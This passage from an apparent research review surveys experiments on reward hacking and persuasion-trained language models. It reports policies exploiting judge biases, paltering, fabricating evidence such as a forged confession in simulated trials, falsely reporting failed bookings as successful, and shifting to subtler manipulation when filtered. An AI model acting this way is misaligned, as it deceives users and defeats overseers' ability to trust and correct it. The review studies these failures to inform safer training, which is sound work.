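N is the number of answers per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that show a certain pattern, and f is the share of those answers that the judge wrongly accepts. So exposure is the number of times per step that training initially rewards the pattern.

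They tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and 14 crude patterns that some judges accept as correct answers, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". On their own, the patterns appeared in only 19 of 174,760 answers, too few to matter, so the team mixed each pattern into the fine-tuning data at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% and rotated these rates across three starting policies. They then did 36 training runs with seven judges.

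In the 12 runs where exploitation took hold, the first pattern to spread always had the highest exposure, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 runs and the highest frequency in only 2. In six further runs, the team added just two patterns and gave the more frequent one the lower acceptance rate. The pattern with the higher exposure again spread first in every run. The time until a pattern took hold was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure.

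All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem, so an accepted answer gets a bigger boost when the judge rejects most of the others. The paper's formula for the boost is √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), where q is the share accepted, which gives about 1.9 at 20% acceptance and 0.7 at 64%.

In two runs, the team also blocked the pattern that had previously won. Another pattern took over, only 10 steps later than the first had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. This is a small, direct demonstration that optimization pressure moves to another flaw when one is blocked, though the experimenters had planted the substitutes themselves.

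*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) offers another reason why some flaws surface early. The researchers gave a judge a known bias, such as a bonus for self-praise or for certain words, and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against it. The policy exploited the bias in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 steps. It did so fastest when the rewarded feature was about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and slowest when good answers seldom had it. The experiments tested only presentation features, but precise details are common in good answers, so a judge's bias toward them might show up early too.

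### Which misleading answers would come first

Exposure suggests that simple omission will appear long before elaborate deception. If a policy writes 256 answers per step, 30% of them leave out an important warning, and raters approve half of those, the exposure is 38 rewarded omissions per step. If one answer in 10,000 arranges true events in a cleverly misleading order and raters approve 90% of those, the exposure is 0.02. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, a pattern was rewarded between 234 and 804 times before it took hold. At constant rates, the omission would reach 500 rewards in about 13 steps, and the misleading order would take about 22,000.

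High exposure isn't enough, though. The judge must also accept the pattern more often than it accepts the policy's other answers to the same prompt. Lyu and colleagues account for this in a refined score that replaces f with f − q. If raters approve half of the answers without the warning but 70% of those with it, the policy will omit the warning less often, despite the omission's high exposure.

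This condition also shows how neutral rewriting could cause substitution. Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are glossy, with an approval rate of 80%. Another 35% are plain and honest, with a rate of 50%, and the remaining 5% are plain but selective, with a rate of 60%. The average approval rate is 68.5%, so training reduces the selective answers, which fall below it. If rewriting lowers the glossy answers' rate to 50%, the average drops to 50.5%, and training increases the selective answers instead. A developer could check for this before training by having raters judge rewritten answers from the starting policy and comparing approval of misleading and honest answers to the same prompts. This check matters most on hard prompts, where honest answers seldom win approval.

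These predictions extrapolate far beyond the evidence. Lyu and colleagues' patterns are fixed strings that contain no argument, and a larger policy may find patterns that nobody listed. Their method also predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more readily later replaced it, so rare but highly persuasive answers could still become dominant in a long run.

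In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied whether a misleading habit spreads beyond the prompts that taught it, using 814 runs that trained small models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". When a judge rewarded a particular wrong answer, the model mostly memorized it for that one question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. Form carried over much better, and in all eight runs that tested a judge that rewarded long answers, the model also gave longer answers to new questions.

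A judge's doubts about a whole kind of question also carried over to the policy. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On questions of this kind that were not in its training, the policy then refused to name 98% of the capitals it had known. The loss did not show up in accuracy or the overall refusal rate.

By analogy, an invented detail about one supplement would probably affect only answers about that supplement, while a general habit of adding precise details or leaving out caveats could spread. A few wrongly rejected warnings about drug interactions might teach a policy to drop such warnings everywhere. Yue and Vance tested only short answers, and when they tried a different refusal task, the judges' rejections did not cluster by category, so the test did not settle the question. They recommend giving the judge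 answers known to be right before training starts and counting its rejections by kind of question. For health advice, a developer could test the judge on true warnings and count rejections separately for interactions, side effects and doses.

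## Training experiments that reward approval or belief change

Rubrics tie the reward to a list and claim checks tie it to evidence, but if the reward depends only on whether someone approves of an answer or comes to believe it, the policy can use any form of persuasion that works. Several teams have trained policies this way. Their runs show which content-level strategies training finds with this kind of reward. They can't show how well rewriting answers into a neutral style would hold up, because none of the teams did that.

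### Raters with three minutes

Wen and colleagues obtained the early result using two tasks. In the reading task, the policy received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then chose an answer and argued for it. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Each policy had 7 billion parameters.

For the reading task, the team trained one policy on a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments and another on a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few ratings of programs to build a reward model for the programming task, so they imitated the raters, who had tried each program on two or three simple inputs in a pilot study. The team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

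Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more money for correct judgments. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Share of judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers that raters approved |
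|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of these runs. In the first row, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both times and tested the programs slightly more after training, so they were not putting in less effort. When the team trained policies on actual correctness instead, wrong answers misled raters far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

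The raters' comments help explain what had changed. The starting model also invented evidence, but it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and some of the model's arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained policies argued consistently, picked out passages that seemed to support the wrong answer, and were better at hiding errors about cause and effect. On a question about open-access journals, a trained policy supported the wrong answer with fabricated statistics about economic gains. One rater wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

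These raters had access to the passage, but 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,700 words, and a person reading at an ordinary speed covers only about a fifth of that in three minutes. A program that looked up each quotation in the passage would not have this problem.

The programming result is less encouraging for automatic checks. Wrong programs from the trained policy often passed all the tests that raters wrote for them (three to five in the cases described), even though training never used those tests. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full benchmark tests for its problem, while the starting model's program passed 58.3% but failed the first test a rater tried. The trained policy's programs were also harder to read, so raters depended more on testing. A policy can evidently learn what a brief check usually covers, and a claim checker that verifies only the easiest claims might have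 the same weakness.

### True statements that sell the wrong product

Selection is easier to study when researchers know everything the policy could have mentioned. Liang and colleagues used a simulated shop in which customers see only the prices of three products and ask an assistant about a feature they need. The assistant has a possibly incomplete table of the products' features. Training rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The next table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the cheapest product had the desired feature.

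| What the assistant's data showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The assistant also answered a separate multiple-choice question about whether the product had the feature. Training changed these answers much less than it changed the assistant's statements to customers, so its main effect was to weaken the link between the two. Liang and colleagues call this indifference to truth "bullshit", after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, and divide it into four forms. Besides paltering, these are unverified claims (confident statements without evidence), weasel words (vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement) and empty rhetoric (fluent text without substance). A language model judged how often each form appeared before and after training.

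| Form | Rise in the shop | Rise on varied assistant roles | Rise on political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |

The habits carried over only weakly to the other two benchmarks, presumably because those benchmarks differ from the shop. Of these habits, weasel words increased least in the shop but most on the other two benchmarks, which fits Yue and Vance's finding that changes in form spread to new questions more readily than changes in content.

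One conversation shows how paltering works. A customer wants the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Before training, the assistant correctly recommends a $302 vacuum. After training, it recommends a $268 one as the "cheapest option that may meet your requirement", although the data doesn't list that vacuum's filter type. It adds several true details, such as that the vacuum is bagless, and says that customers like it. A claim checker with the product data would probably flag only the remark about customers.

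Paltering also became more harmful to buyers. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each form lowered the value of the buyer's choice, with the other forms held constant. On their scale, the loss from paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89, while the loss from unverified claims changed little, from 0.58 to 0.53.

The count of paltering is less reliable than the count of unverified claims. In a check with human annotators, the judge matched the majority view on 90% of answers for unverified claims but only 70% for paltering. The annotators hardly agreed with each other about paltering, scoring 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. They had seen only the conversations, not the assistant's private information, and disclosure theory would suggest that people who don't know what an answer left out can hardly agree on whether the omission was misleading.

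In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on approval from simulated users, some of whom were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the bad consequences. The researchers had set up these users to enjoy the harmful act and then give better ratings, which they admit is unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to omit harms when doing so improves its ratings, but not how often real users would reward the omission.

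In another of their settings, the policy learned to respond to failed bookings by reporting success, carrying on as if nothing had happened, or asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather, a question that makes no checkable claim. In a third, therapy-like setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. The policy learned to recognize them and gave nearly everyone else appropriate answers, so an average over all users would hardly have revealed the problem.

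### A prosecutor rewarded for belief

The most detailed experiment rewards a change in belief directly. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, dating from 1674 to 1913. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had already split the transcripts into separate items of evidence for *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*. Wei and colleagues used 1,121 cases for training and 100 for testing.

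The prosecutor is a Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and it sees the whole list of evidence. The juror, a larger Qwen model, sees only the background of the case and whatever the prosecutor presents. In each of three rounds, the prosecutor argues for conviction and the juror states a probability of guilt. The reward is

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1·f,

where μ₀ is the juror's initial belief, μ₃ the belief after the third round, and f a score for using the right format. A neutral juror starts at 0.5. A stubborn one starts at 0.1 and has instructions to demand overwhelming, corroborated proof.

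Training for 100 steps against the stubborn juror raised the average belief shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one, out of a maximum of 0.90. Fabricated claims rose from about 1 per game to more than 6. By the end, nearly every game against the stubborn juror included a fabrication, compared with 73% of games against the neutral one. The stubborn juror asks for decisive proof, and when the real evidence contains none, the policy can earn the reward by inventing it.

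In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first round, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45. The trained prosecutor then cited a note in one defendant's handwriting, "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell," and a surveillance video from a public house. Neither was in the list of evidence, and surveillance video did not exist at the time.

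The juror's instructions made fabrication unusually effective. They warned that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but added that whatever it revealed "is always true". The juror therefore had reason to allow for omitted evidence but no reason to doubt a forged confession. Raters who feel free to disbelieve a claim would probably reward fabrication less.

Wei and colleagues used the model that played the juror to find the fabrications as well. As an auditor, it was given the list of evidence and looked for specific claims that were missing from it. People who reviewed its verdicts on 30 games agreed with 95% of them, though seeing the verdicts first may have influenced the reviewers. Arguments in which the model found six or more fabrications as an auditor had left it nearly certain of guilt as a juror. This difference came mostly from having the evidence and being told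 to look for unsupported claims. The result is encouraging for claim checking wherever a complete record exists.

However, the auditor's rules for what counted as a fabrication were lenient. They excluded unjustified inferences from real evidence and statements that something was missing, such as "there is no alibi". Both can mislead a juror who hasn't seen the evidence.

The models trained as prosecutors also invented more claims outside the courtroom, when they played a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house or a nutritionist giving advice about energy levels.

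Lighter training has produced much smaller effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two 8-billion-parameter models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, then fine-tuned each model once on the versions a simulated audience preferred. The share of sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9% to at most 1.4% for one model and from 2.3% to at most 2.6% for the other. The share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for the first model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the second. The tasks differ too much from the trials for a direct comparison, but the results are consistent with the view that fabrication increases with optimization pressure.

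The sales examples also show a gradual change. The original pitch for a watch case left out the material. One trained model wrote "high-quality materials", and another version wrote "silicone", which wasn't in the product description. A claim checker would catch "silicone" but might ignore the vaguer phrase.

### Which arguments went with a change of belief

To test whether training favored dishonesty itself or any strategy that worked, Wei and colleagues sorted arguments into 42 strategies, 31 of which they class as aligned and 11 as misaligned. They then collected 8,800 games against the stubborn juror. The prosecutor's prompt gave no advice on strategy in some games, required a single named strategy in others, and listed all 42 in others.

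Some cases are easier to win and some prompts work better in general, which would distort a direct comparison of games with and without a strategy. The team therefore removed the average effect of each case and of each combination of prompt and model, both from the juror's final belief and from the marker for each strategy. They then correlated what was left. A positive correlation means that games using the strategy tended to end with a higher juror belief than the case, prompt and model would predict.

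Misrepresentation (distorting a real item of evidence), false information, and belief coercion (telling the juror what probability or verdict to reach) were among the strategies most strongly associated with higher belief. Training also increased the use of these three the most. But logical appeal and anchoring, which uses an early piece of information as a reference point, were associated with higher belief too. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest strategies, so the policy could learn whichever effective ones were easiest to find.

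These correlations don't prove that a strategy caused the change. A prosecutor may declare that guilt is over 90% certain because the juror already thinks so, which would make belief coercion look more effective than it is. A prosecutor who is losing may start making things up, which would make fabrication look less effective than it is.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) measured a simulated listener's belief during the conversation and used the changes as rewards. The policy learned to find out what the listener thought before trying to change it, and this was a more notable result than any fabrication. Good teachers and manipulative salespeople both do this, and checking each claim separately can't tell them apart.

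The list of 42 has no category for omission, which is its most important gap for the question of neutralized ratings. Its aligned categories even include both framing and the presentation of information that confirms what someone already believes. The analysis therefore can't show how much the juror's belief depended on what the prosecutor left out.

### Deception or error

A prosecutor that invents a note might be able to recognize that the note isn't in the evidence, or it might have lost track of the evidence. Wei and colleagues call the first deception and the second hallucination. To separate them, they took claims that the prosecutors had fabricated before, halfway through and at the end of training, and asked each version whether the claims were true. Sometimes they asked directly and supplied the evidence list, and sometimes they replayed the trial and had the judge interrupt with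 the question.

Later fabrications were easier to recognize than earlier ones. However, later versions of the prosecutor were worse at recognizing any given set of fabrications, and all versions did worse during a trial than when asked directly. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrications are errors rather than deliberate deception.

The test in the middle of a trial is hard to interpret because a policy trained to win that trial might call a false claim true to help its case, even though the prompt requires honesty. Answers to the direct question are better evidence of error, but training to persuade could have affected them too. Liang and colleagues found less damage to what their assistant could report when asked separately, so the balance between deception and error may vary by task.

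A claim checker that has the evidence can reject both kinds of fabrication. The difference matters more when trying to fix the policy, because a policy that is merely confused might improve if it learned to recognize its own fabrications.

### Whether a model juror stands in for a person

Only Wen and colleagues' main results come from human raters working under a time limit. The jurors and users in most of the other experiments were language models, which may find different things persuasive than people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgments of whether an argument would change someone's mind with whether it had changed a real person's mind, and found only slight agreement for every model tested. The models gave too much weight to signs of credibility and to staying on topic, and too little to novelty and emotion.

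That could inflate the reward for invented experts and documents, which make claims look credible. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that simulated listeners built from language models overreacted to trivial persuasion, while one built on an explicit network of probabilities did not. The persuaders' ranking also changed with the listener. A policy trained against one model's beliefs may therefore learn some tricks that would fail on people.

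El and Zou checked this for one of their trained models and found that people preferred its sales pitches to the original model's 56.2% of the time. Some of what the model learned evidently worked on people, though the test doesn't show whether misrepresentation contributed to their preference.

### Attempts at repair

Wei and colleagues first tried telling the prosecutor which strategies it could use and which it must avoid. They also fine-tuned it on games without misaligned strategies, played by the same model or by GPT-5.4-mini. Each reduction below is a drop in the number of different misaligned strategies per game.

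| Repair | When measured | Reduction, 4B model | Reduction, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of strategies | Before reinforcement learning | 6% | 14% |
| List and its own clean games | Before reinforcement learning | 19% | 27% |
| List and GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | Before reinforcement learning | 45% | 16% |
| List and penalty | After 200 steps | 57% | 55% |
| List, GPT-5.4-mini's clean games and penalty | After 200 steps | 72% | 61% |

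Without a penalty, the early gains faded quickly once training rewarded belief change, although prosecutors that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini remained somewhat better than the others. The prompt forbade certain strategies, but the reward didn't penalize them. One prosecutor's reasoning listed these strategies and included a promise to avoid them, but the prosecutor then invented a letter with a precise date.

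The penalty did, by subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy the auditor found. Prosecutors trained with it were also less persuasive than those trained without a penalty, though the combination in the last row gave the best balance of persuasion and honesty. The results looked similar with a juror from another company. The penalty worked better on coercion than on distortion, which includes fabrication.

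One reason may be that the penalty depends on the kinds of strategy used, not on the number of false claims. A game with six fabrications loses the same 0.3 as a game with one. Suppose honest arguments would bring the juror's belief to 0.5 and a forged confession would raise it to 0.95. The forgery adds 0.45 to the reward and the penalty subtracts 0.3, leaving a net gain of 0.15, and further forgeries add no penalty. Penalizing each false claim would at least remove this exemption.

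The team also trained prosecutors to recognize fabrications while still rewarding belief change. The prosecutors learned to do this almost perfectly but used about as many misaligned strategies as before. A policy's own ability to check claims therefore can't replace a check that affects its reward.

Filtering can also change the kind of manipulation a policy uses. When Williams and colleagues had model judges remove problematic conversations from the training data, it helped in some settings, but in others the policy learned subtler manipulation. This result is some of the most direct evidence that blocking obvious misconduct can lead training to favor content that a judge is less likely to notice.

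### What each protocol would catch

Nobody has applied neutral rewriting or claim checking to the answers from all these runs, so the following table is inferred from how the two protocols work. It assumes that the rewriter preserves content and the checker judges each claim separately.

| Strategy that training found | After neutral rewriting | Under claim checking |
|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence, with the full record at hand | Stays | Caught |
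| Invented detail that no available source covers | Stays | Unsupported, but costly only if the rule gives such claims no credit |
| Distorted account of real evidence | Stays | Usually caught by a careful comparison |
| Selected passages or product features | Stay | Pass if accurate |
| Omitted risks or drawbacks | Still missing | Not on the list |
| False implications and faulty causal links | Stay | Often pass because the separate facts are true |
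| Telling the listener what to believe | Tone softens, but the stated verdict stays | Often outside the score |
| Weasel words | Stay if the rewriter keeps hedges | Often pass because the claim is so weak |
| Empty rhetoric | Mostly gone | Mostly outside the score |
| Programs built to pass simple tests | Easier to read, but still wrong | Caught only by more thorough tests |
| Adapting the argument to a particular listener | Stays | Passes if the claims are true |

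Rewriting would remove little of this. It might help indirectly if raters looked more closely at the content once the polish was gone, but paltering and unverified claims, the two forms that rose most in the simulated shop, would remain. These policies were also free to win approval through style, and they learned content-level persuasion anyway. A developer who finds such persuasion after neutralizing the ratings therefore can't assume that neutralizing caused it.

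Claim checking would do much more against the invented notes and statistics if the checker has the relevant record. But if raters' approval remains part of the reward, the policy can still gain by choosing which true claims to include. The theft case shows what this could look like. Even after training with penalties, the prosecutor's first two arguments left out the testimony of a defendant's wife, who said that she had carried the bag into the front room and didn't know how it reached the back room. The prosecutor trained without penalties also left it out of its first two arguments, so the penalties didn't cause the omission, but they didn't discourage it either.

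Wei and colleagues could use their existing records to test whether penalties make such omissions more common. Their auditor lists the evidence each prosecutor used, and Cheng and colleagues labeled how strongly each item points toward or away from guilt. If prosecutors trained with penalties invent less but also use a smaller share of the evidence that points away from guilt, training has shifted them from fabricating evidence to using it selectively.

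## Experiments on people: how much persuasion is carried by content

Model jurors may respond to different things than people do, so they can't show how much of an argument's force comes from its facts and how much from its delivery. Experiments on people are a better guide. Style-normalized rewriting can remove only the force that comes from delivery, so if people respond mainly to facts, a neutral rewrite will persuade them almost as well as the original.

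### More claims, more persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the team compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

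Each model followed one of eight prompts. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could shifted opinion by 8.3 points. Those told to use facts and evidence shifted it most, by 10.6 points. Moral reframing, which ties the position to the participant's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the participant's views before arguing, both did worse than the plain instruction to persuade. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points.

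The team also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of opinion change. The correlation was 0.76, but with so few prompts the plausible range is 0.05 to 0.99. Across all conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion, and 75% among models that AI companies had fine-tuned.

A model with web search then checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. Most changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

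| Change | Persuasion, in points | Share of claims rated accurate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| A reward model picks the replies (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Instruction to invent information (Llama 405B) | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |
| Most persuasive combinations instead of the average one | +6.5 | −14.0 |

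The fourth row suggests that being false doesn't make a claim more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also had no extra effect once the team controlled for the total number of claims. Accuracy may have fallen as a side effect, perhaps because a model that states more facts runs out of ones it can state reliably.

The last row can also be read more favorably. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, the most persuasive combinations made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. Listeners therefore heard roughly seven times as many false claims, but also more than three times as many true ones.

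### Choosing replies that change minds

The reward-model result is especially relevant to training because the team optimized replies for their effect on people, then tested them on other people. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted change. This best-of-n sampling applied moderate optimization pressure, about 1.6 nats of KL divergence per reply at n = 12.

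Selecting among candidate replies raised the persuasive effect of the two Llama models by about a third, from a baseline of 7.3 points. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models that companies had fine-tuned gained only 0.6 points on average, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for selection to matter.

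The number of claims explains little of the gain. Selection added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models' output, which at 0.30 points each accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points. The reward model must also have selected for something else, such as better-chosen facts, a better order or a more persuasive style. A neutral rewrite would remove only the style. The team could estimate style's share of the gain by rewriting selected and unselected replies in the same plain style and showing them to new participants.

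### Removing the facts or changing the manner

Other researchers have varied the elements of a persuasive conversation more directly. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

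To find out why, the same team ran eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people in *Just the facts* (2025). The effect persisted when the AI was concise, when participants knew it was meant to change their minds, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the AI had to argue without counterevidence.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) varied the manner of the conversation but kept the evidence the same. They told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, and gave the model either a neutral or a more human tone. Neither change made a detectable difference to how much belief fell, which was about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other ideas that most experts reject.

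Facts also seem to matter when chatbots try to persuade voters. In a 2025 study, chatbots promoted candidates to Canadian and Polish voters. When the researchers barred the chatbots from citing facts, their persuasive effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, according to Science in Poland. The remaining effect includes the influence of reasoning and appeals to values as well as style, so style alone probably contributed less.

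These comparisons are somewhat lopsided, though, because banning evidence is a much bigger change than making the tone more human. None of these experiments gave people the same facts in both a polished and a plain version, which is the comparison that matters for neutral rewriting.

An answer's style may also affect how readers see its source. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive in arguing against common misconceptions about economics when people perceived it as politically biased. If partisan wording makes a model seem biased, a neutral rewrite could remove that cue and make a one-sided answer more persuasive.

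### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with 56 debaters, each a semifinalist or better in a major international contest, and helps identify what gives AI its advantage. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points, compared with about 14 for the AI models. After practicing against the AI and studying their own transcripts, 43 of the debaters reached 9.7 points.

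The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. The team therefore made the AI match the debaters' approximate length and speed, and it then only tied with the coached debaters. Its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, a loss of two thirds, but it lost only about 30% of its persuasive effect. If claims are what persuades people, the first dozen account for most of the effect.

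The limits also lowered participants' ratings of the AI. Ratings of its arguments and of how much participants had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7.

This comparison changes length, speed and the number of claims at once, but other results also suggest that claims matter most. When the team analyzed claims and words together, claims had the stronger link with persuasion. Confident wording didn't explain the AI's advantage. The AI used fewer intensifying words and fewer hedges than people, and adjusting for both left its advantage intact.

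Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Relationships between averages always look stronger than they are in individual conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues also can't tell whether each claim adds a little to persuasion or whether more claims make it likelier that one suits the listener. Or people may treat a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

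All three explanations are a problem for neutral rewriting, which is supposed to keep every claim. Shortening the answers would help, but it would remove facts from honest answers too. Claim checking would remove the false claims, but some of its scoring rules, such as the detail term in Meta's factuality reward and the recall term in VeriScore, give credit for more supported claims. A policy trained on these rules could become more persuasive whether or not its facts support the right conclusion.

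### Arguing for a false theory with true statements

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing whether a perfect claim checker would stop a model from spreading false beliefs. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either for or against it. A fact-check of the theories in the first three experiments found 91% of them false and 2% true.

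In the first two experiments, GPT-4o was allowed to lie. In the third, it was told to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". The table shows the change in belief on a 0–100 scale.

| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, lying allowed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard, lying allowed | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
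| Standard, only true statements allowed | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

One sentence in the prompt thus cut the harmful effect by about 60% and left the beneficial one nearly unchanged. This is the best evidence that requiring the model to be truthful can sharply limit harm. When the model was free to lie, the truth had no advantage on average, although changes of 40 points or more were more common when the model argued against the theory than when it argued for it (16% of participants, compared with 7%, in the first experiment).

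However, part of the improvement came from the model not following its instructions. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was told to promote the theory using only true statements, it failed to do so, often because it ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, belief rose by about 7.6 points, or 64% of the standard model's effect. So roughly 40% of the reduction came from the model not promoting the theory and 60% from weaker arguments. Even the 7.6 points may be too high for a typical theory, because the model presumably kept promoting the theory more often when some true facts supported it.

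A policy trained for approval might not change sides as readily. If users like answers that confirm their suspicions, training will discourage the model from contradicting them. It may also make the model better at choosing misleading facts, which nobody had trained GPT-4o to do. The remaining effect is therefore a poor guide to what a heavily trained policy could achieve with true statements.

Costello and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. They distinguish the local truth of each claim from the global truth of the conclusion that the claims together support. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.5 points in the second experiment and 5.1 in the third. The 5.1-point figure includes conversations in which the model was told to use only true statements.

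The fourth experiment used newer models and again allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23 points, with 41% of its claims false. Grok 4 raised it by 21 points with 82% false, and Gemini 3 Pro by 16 points with 89% false. The models that made a higher share of false claims were evidently not more convincing. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions and lowered belief by 14 points.

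After the first two experiments, participants had another conversation that corrected the model's false claims, and this brought their belief below its starting level. But an answer that palters misleads mostly through true statements, so correcting it would mean supplying the missing context.

### Accurate but misleading vaccine stories

Outside the laboratory, the harm from misleading facts also depends on how many people see them. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) combined survey experiments on 18,725 people with machine learning to estimate the effect of 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines. The links circulated on Facebook in the United States from January to March 2021.

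CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research center, reported the main figures. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false got 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of all views of vaccine links. Seeing one reduced a person's intention to get vaccinated more than seeing an unflagged story did. But unflagged stories that suggested the vaccine was harmful reached so many more people that their total effect was 46 times as large. They lowered vaccination intentions by 2.28 percentage points per user, compared with 0.05 for the flagged links.

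One *Chicago Tribune* article got over 50 million views. Its headline reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after his vaccination and that the authorities were investigating the death. A claim checker would rate each of those facts as accurate, but the headline can still give readers a false idea of the risk because it leaves out how many vaccinated people died and how many would have died anyway.

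The 46-fold gap is an estimate, because the team measured the effect of 130 headlines on what people said they would do and predicted the effect of the other links. The flagged links had a larger effect per view, so the gap doesn't mean that true stories persuade better than lies.

A trained policy's total effect on users, though, is also the effect of each misleading answer multiplied by the number of such answers. If claim checking makes each one half as persuasive but training makes them three times as common, users end up worse off. But the missing context may be easier to supply in a chatbot's answer than in a headline, and a rubric could require it.

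### Changing an opinion and grading an answer

Persuasive content can leave people better informed. The dialogues that reduced belief in conspiracy theories relied on evidence, and developers want raters to respond to evidence. A rating protocol that gives content more weight should therefore help good arguments as well as misleading ones. But people in these experiments seldom noticed which claims were false. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

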